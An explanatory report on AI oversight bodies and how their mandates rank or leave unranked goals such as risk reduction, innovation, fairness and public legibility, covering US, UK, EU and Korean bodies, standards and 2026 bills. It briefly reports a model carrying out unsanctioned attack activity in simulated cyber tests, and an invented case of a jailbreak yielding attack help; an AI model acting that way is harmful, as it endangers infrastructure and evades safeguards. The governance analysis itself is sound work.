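# Stated priorities for AI oversight bodies with conflicting goals

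## AI oversight bodies, their goals and what it means to state a priority

An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests AI systems, sets standards for them or supervises them, whether or not it has legal powers. Governments and founders ask most such bodies to pursue several goals, such as reducing the risks of AI, helping innovation, protecting fairness and keeping the public informed. A body's mandate is the text that defines its purpose. It may be a statute, a ministerial decision, a charter or a mission page, and it often leaves open which goal takes priority when two conflict. A priority statement is a public text, fixed before particular decisions arise, from which anyone can learn which goal prevails. Supporters expect such statements to make oversight bodies easier to hold to account and harder for industry to capture.

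### Evaluators, standards bodies and safety institutes

Evaluators test AI systems and report what they find. Many are private firms or non-profits whose only power is to publish, and they need the developer's consent to see a model before its release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by outside testers they select. A tester who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient with the developer. The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits.

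Standards bodies write the methods that others use, such as how to run a test or what records to keep. *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help in applying good practice. A standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a regulator refers to it. Industry may also write its own standards. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US Director of National Intelligence may permit leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

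Safety institutes are technical government bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three had a mandate centred on the safety of advanced AI, made testing central to their work, and had no regulatory powers. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of a ministry. It can publish a worrying result or warn ministers, but it cannot stop a launch. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, regulates the whole AI market in the Union. It is part of the European Commission, which can restrict a model's access to that market under the Union's AI Act.

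An oversight body's powers limit what its priorities can achieve. An institute that cannot block a release can apply its priorities only to what it tests first, whom it tells and what it publishes. Some older regulators have the same problem. The OECD's *Getting governance of regulators right for the green transition* surveyed 184 regulators of energy, water, transport and communications. Of the 78 with environmental objectives in law, eight had no legal power to consider the environment in their decisions.

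### Four goals and one invented decision

Risk reduction means making serious harm from AI less likely or less severe. Innovation means that developers can build and sell useful systems without needless delay or cost. Fairness means working to stop AI systems from treating people worse because of the group they belong to. Public legibility means that outsiders can understand what a body tested, what it found and how those findings led to its decision. A body can still be criticised over goals it leaves out. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts faulted the first safety institutes for specialising so narrowly that they might neglect competitiveness and innovation, or fairness and bias.

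Suppose a government institute tests a model ten days before its release and finds a prompting method that gets around the model's refusals. The testers use it to get usable help with attacking a water plant's control system. They also get the model to rank job applicants, a task it normally declines, and it ranks identical CVs lower when the names suggest an ethnic minority. The developer will launch on time and expects a fix to take three months. The institute can now publish either a full report that includes the method or a redacted one that gives both findings but omits the method. It can also stay silent until the fix is made and then publish everything.

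| Goal | Full report now | Redacted report now | Full report after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Worst: attackers get a working method | Best: users get a warning, attackers get no method | Middle: the method no longer works, but users go three months without a warning |
| Innovation | Worst: customers cancel and rivals learn the weakness | Middle: the launch goes ahead under suspicion | Best: the launch goes ahead undisturbed |
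| Fairness | Best: employers and applicants can repeat the test | Middle: employers know of the bias but cannot measure it themselves | Worst: three months of biased rankings before anyone knows |
| Public legibility | Best: outsiders can check everything | Worst: outsiders must take the findings on trust | Middle: complete, but late |

Individual cells are open to dispute. For instance, a redacted warning also alerts attackers that there is something to look for. But each of the three options is best for at least one goal, so an institute with an unranked list of goals could choose any option and justify the choice by its mandate. This freedom is priority ambiguity, which *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) defines, following Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey, as "the level of interpretive leeway in deciding on priorities among multiple goals". Chun and Rainey's measure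 combines the number of long-term goals and the number of annual targets in an agency's planning documents. It is a rough proxy, because an agency with ten ranked goals would score as more ambiguous than one with two unranked goals.

Real institutes face such decisions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the institute's tests of the model before OpenAI released it. In simulated cyber evaluations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, and the institute published a testing report with the finding. Other kinds of regulators also face conflicting goals. In the OECD survey, 46 of the 106 regulators with power to consider the environment had met or expected trade-offs with other aims, most often with cost-effectiveness. Sweden's transport regulator raised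 a conflict with safety, because the safest flight path is not always the greenest.

### Forms of priority statement

Under a strict ranking, a lower goal counts only when the options are equal on every higher one. If risk reduction ranks first, the institute publishes the redacted report without consulting the other three rows of the table. If fairness ranks first, it publishes everything now, and if innovation ranks first, it waits. Exact ties are rare, so goals below the top one seldom affect the decision. With risk reduction first, even a tiny gain in safety would justify any loss on the other goals. The top goal's dominance appeals to people who want a firm rule, but it is also the main objection to strict rankings.

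A body with primary and secondary goals pursues the secondary goal only so far as it does not harm the primary one. The secondary goal is a standing task for the staff, not just a tie-breaker. If risk reduction is primary and public legibility secondary, the institute starts from the redacted report and adds whatever would not help an attacker: sample sizes, scoring rules, bias figures for each group, and the date on which it will release the method. Many economic regulators work within a similar limit. The OECD notes that they could not promote environmental goals where doing so would compromise their primary objectives in law. How much this limit constrains the staff depends on how the body interprets "harm". The arrangement is close to a strict ranking if the slightest harm counts, but it leaves the staff most of their discretion if only grave harm does.

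When one goal has a floor, the body pursues another goal as far as it can once the first has reached a stated minimum. For example, a rule might forbid the institute to publish anything that would let a person without specialist training carry out an attack, and require it to publish as much as possible otherwise. If only people with specialist training could use the water-plant method, the institute publishes the full report now, even though the redacted one would be safer, because the rule gives no weight to safety beyond the minimum.

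Numerical weights determine how much a gain on one goal counts against a loss on another. Staff score each option on each goal, multiply the scores by published weights and add up the results. No goal has absolute priority, so a large gain in fairness can outweigh a small loss in safety. The scoring is the weak point because only the weights are fixed in advance, and officials who want a particular answer can try to get it by adjusting the scores.

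Exclusion removes a goal from the body's remit, usually on the understanding that someone else will look after it. If the institute must ignore innovation, the launch date and the lost sales no longer count, which removes the only row in which waiting for the repair leads. The choice between the full and the redacted report stays open, because excluding one goal does not rank the others. Exclusion also differs from ranking a goal last, since a last-ranked goal can still break a tie.

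### Explaining afterwards and splitting the agency

Two other remedies are often given the same name. The first is a duty to explain conflicts, which requires the body to publish how and why it settled each important conflict but not to rank its goals in advance. The institute could still choose any of the three options, provided it gave its reasons. Such a duty can coexist with priorities, and OECD guidance recommends both. It recommends that ministers or legislators give clear direction on resolving trade-offs, and that regulators make explicit the trade-offs in their decisions. If there is only a duty to explain, readers can't be sure whether the reasons led to the decision or were found afterwards to justify it. They can still compare the reasons from one year to the next, and the published explanations may come to serve somewhat like precedent.

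Splitting an agency gives the conflicting goals to separate bodies. In the invented case, one institute would handle misuse and another bias. Each would have a clear purpose, but both institutes' findings would rest on the same prompting method, so the bias institute might publish what the misuse institute wants to keep secret. An OECD discussion of authorities with several functions treats some conflict as inevitable and raises the question of whether one institution can resolve it internally or two can resolve it better by talking to each other. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan uses a formal model and finds that priority ambiguity harms an agency's performance, but that one agency with competing missions can still do better than two when the underlying tasks need coordination.

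### Who issues a statement and who can undo it

A legislature can write priorities into statute, and then only another statute can remove them. One argument for doing this is democratic. Trade-offs between goals often involve judgements about who should bear a burden, and the OECD observes that such questions normally belong to people who answer to voters. When governments give regulators long, contradictory lists of objectives, they leave those choices to officials.

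Ministers can act faster, which suits a field that changes every few months, but their successors can reverse their decisions just as fast. The British institute is part of a ministry, so it has little protection from such reversals. An executive can also change an agency's public pages quickly. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". By the next afternoon, NIST's overview page, which dates from 2017, was titled "Super intelligence". The order did not change the agency's goals, but a mission page would be no harder to edit.

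A body can also adopt a statement itself, and can then drop it without anyone else's approval. Publicity protects the statement, because people would notice if the body withdrew it a week before an awkward finding. A self-imposed rule may help staff refuse a developer, but it gives them little basis for resisting a minister.

Statutes have limits too. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues that two US Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have newly constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Lee found an older sign of the same weakness among 115 federal agencies, where those that drew more attention from Congress and the president had more ambiguous priorities. Boards, fixed terms and required qualifications for agency heads weakened the link with congressional attention, but none of the safeguards Lee examined weakened the link with presidential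 attention. These findings are correlations, and they concern ambiguity in general rather than whether a written ranking survives.

### Accountability, capture and political redirection

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an explanation, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to public embarrassment. Transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. If the institute puts its full report online but no one has the standing to question it, that would not count as accountability under Bovens's definition.

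The forum also needs standards to judge by. Johan Olsen's concept of accountability, quoted in the *Introduction* to a later study of the subject, includes making and applying standards for assessing conduct. A priority statement is most directly useful as such a standard. The OECD similarly claims that outsiders who scrutinise a regulator need clear objectives to know how to hold it to account, though it offers this as guidance and not as a measured effect.

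Capture occurs when an industry's own efforts steer a body's decisions away from the public interest and towards that industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require that policy shift consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so a decision that happens to suit companies is not enough to prove capture. An investigator needs an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate industry action strong enough to explain a good part of the shift. Some famous evidence fails this test. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss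 point out that it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the public still gains from regulation, but less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency.

The definition of capture depends on the public interest, which is hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, so that an agency is captured when it serves industry instead of statutory intent. A mandate that ranks its goals therefore makes capture easier to judge than an unranked one. But Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that industry can capture the law as well as its application. If companies wrote the ranking, an agency that followed it faithfully would serve them without counting as captured.

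Political redirection, in which a government changes a body's goals or suppresses its findings, is a separate danger from capture and may or may not serve industry. If the developer in the invented case repeatedly used its control over model access to persuade the institute to wait, that would be capture. If a minister ordered the institute to stay silent to avoid spoiling a trade visit, that would be political redirection, possibly against the wishes of the developer's rivals. If the minister gave that order because the developer had lobbied for it, that would be both.

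### What would count as evidence

If a priority statement helps, it should make decisions easier to predict. A researcher could test this by giving informed outsiders the statement and the facts of a case, asking them to forecast the decision, and comparing their accuracy with that of forecasts for a body that has no statement. Outsiders who know that risk reduction ranks first should predict the redacted report, whereas an unranked list would give them little basis for a forecast. Predictability alone is weak evidence that the statement helps, because an agency that always gives in to industry is also predictable.

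Stating a priority should also make departures from it visible. An institute that ranks risk first but withholds its finding until after the launch has broken its own rule, and a parliamentary committee can establish this by comparing the stated priorities with the record of the decision. A fair test is whether independent readers agree on which decisions were departures. They would also have to check the facts behind each decision, since officials who want to wait can technically comply with the ranking by classifying the capability as not dangerous.

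The most telling sign that a stated priority works would be that pressure changes outcomes less. Researchers could test this by comparing cases in which a developer or a minister had a great deal at stake with similar cases in which they had little. The difference in outcomes should be smaller where a statement exists. This effect is hard to observe because successful pressure leaves few traces. Governments willing to bind themselves may also be the ones that would have left the agency alone anyway, though comparing the same body before and after it adopts a statement removes part of this second problem. Pressure from developers and pressure from ministers need to be measured separately, because a statement could help an institute resist a company but give it no protection when a minister rewrites the statement.

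## What the mandates of AI oversight bodies say

Most AI oversight bodies have mandates that list several goals without ranking them. Where lawmakers or ministers have settled a conflict between goals in advance, they have usually either dropped one of the goals or written a clause about one kind of decision, placed far from the opening list of aims.

### Three names for one American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that its vision revolved around mitigating the risks of models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute's May 2024 strategy paper rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. If safety makes innovation possible, the two goals seldom conflict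 and nobody needs to rank them.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and added that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence he promised that the centre would enhance innovation while ensuring that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. The two sentences are consistent if "these standards" means only the old rules. Lutnick would then be requiring a minimum level of security and leaving developers free to innovate once a system reaches it. But the statement does not specify that level,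 and a reader could equally take innovation to be the main goal and the mention of security to be a reassurance.

Observers also disagreed about how much the announcement changed. Nextgov described it as another sign that the administration put innovation first. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

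In September 2026, President Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced, and by late November the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump at the same time backed industry self-regulation and pledged to preserve the American lead over China. Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

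The centre's tasks barely moved. Its current mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, introduces it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, as Lutnick's statement did, and gives the same six tasks:

- develop security guidelines, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
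- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate tests and test methods with other federal agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and ensure American dominance of international standards.

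The 2026 task list replaces "AI" with "SI" and the name of one NIST laboratory with references to NIST staff, but is otherwise identical to the 2025 list. The centre's title alone would give the misleading impression that its mandate changed sharply in 2026.

The second and sixth tasks can conflict directly. If the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model and publishes it, foreign governments gain a reason to regulate that model. If it doesn't publish, it protects American firms from regulation but leaves the model's users uninformed. The page has no rule for choosing between these options and no requirement to explain the choice. In the invented case from the previous section, the water-plant method falls within the centre's remit, because its instructions are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Staff could tell the developer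 and other agencies about the method without telling the public, and still be within their mandate. None of the six tasks mentions the biased ranking of job applicants.

When NIST (2026) briefed its outside advisory committee in March, it presented the centre's work under five focus areas instead of six tasks. The first was to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy. The others, in order, were to shape the international environment in favour of American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. The slide does not rank these areas, and the same briefing described tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Still, the slide lists domestic adoption first, while the mission page mentions adoption only in relation to foreign systems. A committee that wanted to hold the centre to its purpose would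 therefore have two different statements of that purpose.

According to the same briefing, NIST plans to write security standards for AI data centres that "balance considerations on security, construction latency, operational friction, upgradeability, etc." Balancing goals that can conflict is reasonable, but until the draft appears, outsiders cannot tell how many months of construction delay NIST would accept for a gain in security.

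None of this wording is set out in statute. The centre exists because Lutnick created it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, and a draft bill of June 2026 would have written it into law. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the draft's proposed tasks for the centre, including voluntary standards for AI security, evaluations of AI systems, support for tools that detect synthetic content, and the licensing of private auditors. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the centre's intended role as the government's technical authority on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Such a law would protect the centre from being closed by the next secretary, but it would not by itself settle which task comes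 first.

### Britain drops a goal

The 2023 founding paper of Britain's AI Safety Institute set its mission as minimising surprise to the country and humanity from rapid advances in AI, and listed societal impacts among the things it would evaluate. On 14 February 2025 the technology ministry renamed it the AI Security Institute and changed its scope. In the announcement, the ministry directed the institute towards serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

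The announcement was unusually explicit in excluding bias from the institute's work. Outsiders who wanted tests for bias would have to look elsewhere, but the announcement did not name a body to take over the work. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with a new exclusion unless the institute was already doing little on bias.

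The remaining goals are unranked even after bias was dropped. An earlier text, from February 2024, ranks two of them, but only for publication. In it, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate its tests, and would publish selected results, subject to limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Security and commercial confidentiality therefore take priority over public legibility, and the priority given to commercial confidentiality is a concession to developers. In the invented case, this rule prevents the institute from publishing the full report while the method still works. It doesn't settle whether the institute should publish the redacted version before the launch or wait for the repair, the question in which the developer has the strongest interest.

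### European and Asian mandates

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the longest list of aims. The Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and supporting innovation. As in Lutnick's statement, "while ensuring" can mean either that protection is a minimum that nothing may breach or that it is one more aim on the list. The order of the aims, with innovation last, carries no legal weight.

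Unlike Article 1, four later articles rank the Act's goals, each putting protection ahead of market access or lighter regulation for one defined decision. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring, so a developer cannot defend them by pointing to their economic benefits. Article 57 lets authorities suspend tests in regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out new systems under supervision, if they find significant risks to health, safety or rights that cannot be effectively mitigated. Article 82 lets a national authority demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 7 allows the Commission to take a system off the high-risk list only if the removal does not lower the overall level of protection in Union law.

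The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, has a less clear hierarchy of goals. The Commission's January 2024 decision establishing the office tasks it with implementing the Act, monitoring AI markets and technologies, supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI, and contributing to international work. The same office therefore enforces the Act and promotes AI. If it fines a developer or restricts a model, the Union's treaties require the Commission to state its reasons, and the developer can challenge them in court. This duty is stronger than the American or British institute's, but it applies only to formal measures, so the Commission may not have to explain a decision not to open a case.

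South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. Article 1 of the Act pairs the protection of people's rights and dignity with national competitiveness. The institute had opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, presented it as a partner rather than a regulator, one that would help Korean companies by removing risks that hold them back abroad. Japan's institute, set up in February 2024 inside the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, has a more technical focus and studies methods and standards for evaluating AI safety. A body that develops test methods can avoid many of the conflicts faced by a body that decides on releases, but someone still has to choose which harms the tests will measure.

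### Standards that require a ranking or an explanation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, discusses trade-offs more openly than most mandates do. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest and gives no general ranking of the others. In its examples of conflict, a developer may have to give up some privacy to make a system easier to interpret, and privacy-protecting techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. The framework advises organisations to resolve such conflicts according to the context, in a transparent and justifiable way.

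That amounts to a duty to explain conflicts, though compliance is voluntary. The framework also sets something close to a minimum standard. Where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent serious harm, it advises developers to stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, and therefore which risks are unacceptable.

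The framework's list of concerns can also change with political priorities. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Deleting those references would not change the relative priority of the seven characteristics, but it would leave users with fewer terms for describing a conflict, and they do not have to justify a conflict that nobody has recorded.

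IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by an international engineers' association, requires design teams to rank the values at stake in a system. The team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. With those people, it collects the values at stake, using several ethical theories as prompts, then groups and ranks them. It turns the leading values into design requirements and records the value behind each one. For example, a team building a tool to screen job applicants might rank fairness above speed and privacy above convenience. An auditor could later check whether the design followed that order.

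The standard sets the procedure but leaves the order to the team and its managers, so of two companies that followed it faithfully, one could rank fairness first and the other last. It also covers the design of one system, not the conduct of an oversight body. It does show that people who disagree can make and record a ranking before they face the hard choices, if the case is narrow enough to discuss. A ministry that wanted an institute to rank its goals could borrow the procedure.

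In Europe, a committee called CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 works out much of the detail. Two of the Union's recognised standards organisations formed it to write AI standards that meet the needs of the European market and society and underpin Union law and values. Once the Commission has cited one of these standards in the Union's official journal, a developer that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, participants in this work should promote investment, innovation and competitiveness while respecting fundamental rights and ensuring a balanced representation of interests. The legislature leaves these goals unranked, and the committee's members settle conflicts between them by consensus and then by votes of national standards bodies. The choice of an acceptable error rate, for instance, can determine how much bias is lawful in practice,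 though outsiders may see it as a purely technical matter.

### Private evaluators and the texts compared

Private evaluators write their own mandates, which tend to be shorter. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, has described its mission as developing scientific methods to assess catastrophic risks from AI and enabling good decisions about its development. Transluce, another non-profit, describes its aim as building open technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. Neither mandate includes promoting the industry, so neither has the conflict found in the American centre's page. Evaluators do face a different conflict, because they depend on developers for access. Publishing a harsh finding may prevent them from making later ones, and a mission to assess catastrophic risk does not specify whether they should publish it anyway.

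| Text | Main goals | Ranking | Who settles conflicts | Duty to publish reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's mission page | Security, help for industry, competition, less foreign regulation | None | The centre, under the Commerce Secretary | None |
| UK institute's published aims | Serious security risks | Bias excluded; confidentiality limits publication | The institute, under ministers | None |
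| EU AI Act | Market, uptake, safety, rights, innovation | None in Article 1; protection first in some later articles | Commission and national authorities, then courts | Reasons for formal measures |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Rights, dignity, competitiveness, protection from AI risks | None in its statement of purpose | Science ministry | None specific to the institute |
| NIST's risk framework | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | No general order | The organisation that uses it | Voluntary |
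| JTC 21's remit | Market and social needs, Union law and values | None | Committee members and national bodies | None for each trade-off |
| IEEE 7000 | Values collected for each system | Required, in an order the users choose | Design team and managers | Internal record, shared with stakeholders as appropriate |
| METR's mission | Assessing catastrophic risk, informing decisions | None | METR | None |

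The table compares the wording of mandates, which can be a poor guide to what the bodies do. The American page refers only to voluntary agreements with developers. However, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If that is right, the government already exercises a power over releases that the centre's mandate does not mention. In other cases, a body has a clear rule that nobody applies.

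Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tries to look beyond the wording of mandates by rating six arrangements for governing AI on a four-point scale. An arrangement earns the top rating only if its mechanisms work in practice, not just in a founding text. The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices rates as strong on accountability because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, answers to advisory committees and Congress, and can order recalls. Rost did the rating alone and warns that another analyst could reasonably differ on borderline cases. Looking at practice is still the right approach. To learn whether a priority guides a body, a researcher needs a series of decisions in which the body's goals conflicted, and mission pages don't include these.

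### The American bills of 2026

Three bills before the US Congress would replace voluntary arrangements with law. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a formula for settling conflicts, though it does not rank goals. It defines the level of risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incidents covered include help with weapons, unsupervised cyber-attacks and a model's escape from human control.

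The bill does not specify how to compare benefits with risks, but the simplest method is to multiply each outcome by its probability. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, its expected loss is $500 million, so it passes if its expected benefits are $2 billion. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk. A strict ranking with safety first would require the safeguard, and so would any sensible comparison of its costs and benefits. The bill's definition alone would not, because the model's benefits already exceed its risk. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, whereas a fixed floor would hold every model to the same limit.

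Private organisations would do much of this weighing. Developers large enough to fall under the strictest rules would be assessed by an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Two auditors could value the same benefits differently and both keep their licences. The bill does require auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, which addresses capture more directly than a ranking would.

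The duties to explain decisions are narrower than the power to weigh conflicting goals. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the size thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, and publish the conclusion and its basis. A large developer that makes a significant change to its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

The bill has no statement of purposes between its title and its definitions, one of which introduces the Under Secretary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, mainly criticizes how little the bill says about the office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor, said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States the global leader in AI, but he did not rank these goals in the remarks quoted in Ripon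 Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A licence can set a minimum standard, since a model that fails the test stays off the market however useful it is. How far it does so depends on the test. If officials may weigh a model's benefits against its dangers when they decide on approval, licensing becomes another balancing exercise with a stronger penalty.

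The SAFE AI Act, which three House members published in outline in November, looks more like a floor, since models would have to meet government safety standards and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues add that the regulator could require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated bounds. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs also uses the word "floor", but to mean that states could adopt stronger protections than the federal ones. Among the sponsors, Jacobs emphasizes public safety and national security, Celeste Maloy emphasizes clear rules for companies, and Don Beyer emphasizes "responsible AI innovation".

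All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose founding statute gives it the duty to foster, promote and develop American commerce. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would instead put its testing programme in the Energy Department, and promoting the industry is not among the programme's purposes. The bill's stated purposes are to give Congress evidence for overseeing AI and to enable it to protect citizens. The SAFE outline would give the power to limit AI development to the centre that now serves as industry's main point of contact. Unless Congress or the Commerce Secretary also rewrote the centre's mission page, the same staff would restrain American developers while arguing against burdensome regulation of them abroad.

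## Formal models of agencies with several goals

Economists have built mathematical models of people and agencies that serve several goals at once, but hardly any of these models explicitly rank the goals. Most concern what overseers reward or how they divide tasks between agencies, so they are only indirectly relevant to priority statements. The main exception is a group of models about missions, in which officials work harder if outsiders know which goal they are pursuing.

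### Rewarding the task that is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) who hires someone (the agent) to do several tasks. The principal cannot see how the agent divides effort among the tasks. The principal sees only signals of performance, which are partly due to chance, and some tasks give no signal at all. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. Because the agent dislikes risk, the principal must pay extra to make up for the uncertainty in the bonus.

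The results depend mostly on how tiring the agent finds the work. In the simplest version, this depends only on the total hours worked, however they are split between tasks, and each further hour is more tiring than the last. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the agent is happy to do some work without a bonus. Up to that amount, the agent doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the principal's wishes.

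Suppose the staff of an AI institute will work 100 days a month for a flat salary. They can issue test reports or search for unknown hazards. The ministry counts the reports but cannot measure the searching, because a month without discoveries may mean either poor searching or nothing to find. Let the value of the month's work be the square root of the product of the days spent on reports and the days spent on searching. The work then has no value if either task gets no days, and each further day moved from the neglected task to the other lowers the value by more than the last one did.

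| Days on reports | Days on searching | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the staff earn a flat salary, the director asks them to split their days evenly between searching and reports, and they do. The ministry then offers a bonus for every report. The staff now earn extra for a day on reports but not for a day of searching, and both are equally tiring, so they spend all their days on reports. The bonus may persuade them to work 110 days, but the value is still zero because nobody is searching. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the principal should pay a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. Their proof assumes that the work is worthless without the unmeasured task.

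Tasks usually compete less completely than this, and a small bonus may then be worthwhile. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, goes through the case in which the principal can measure only one of two tasks. The best bonus, *b*, is:

*b* = (*v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *s*)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of an extra day on reports and on searching, and *k* is the number of searching days that staff give up for each day they add to reports. The denominator lowers the bonus if staff dislike risk (*r*), if luck affects the count (*σ*²) or if it takes a lot of money to change their effort (*s*). Ignoring risk, if a day of either kind is worth 1 and *k* is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4, compared with 1 if reports were the only task. If a day of searching is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is −0.2, so the ministry should discourage reports.

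Evidence from organizations other than regulators suggests that people respond strongly to rewards tied to measured output. Acemoglu's lecture cites a car-glass installer where productivity rose 35% after a switch from salaries to piece rates, though part of the rise may reflect who chose to work there. It also cites research finding that strong incentives led Colombian soldiers to murder civilians and dress the bodies as guerrillas. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to American electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure.

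The multitask model does not include a ranking of goals, but it suggests when one would work. Staff on flat pay lose nothing by following their director's stated priorities, so a statement that puts searching first could redirect them. If budgets or promotions depend on the number of reports, staff would be acting against their own interests by following the same statement, so it will probably fail unless the rewards change too.

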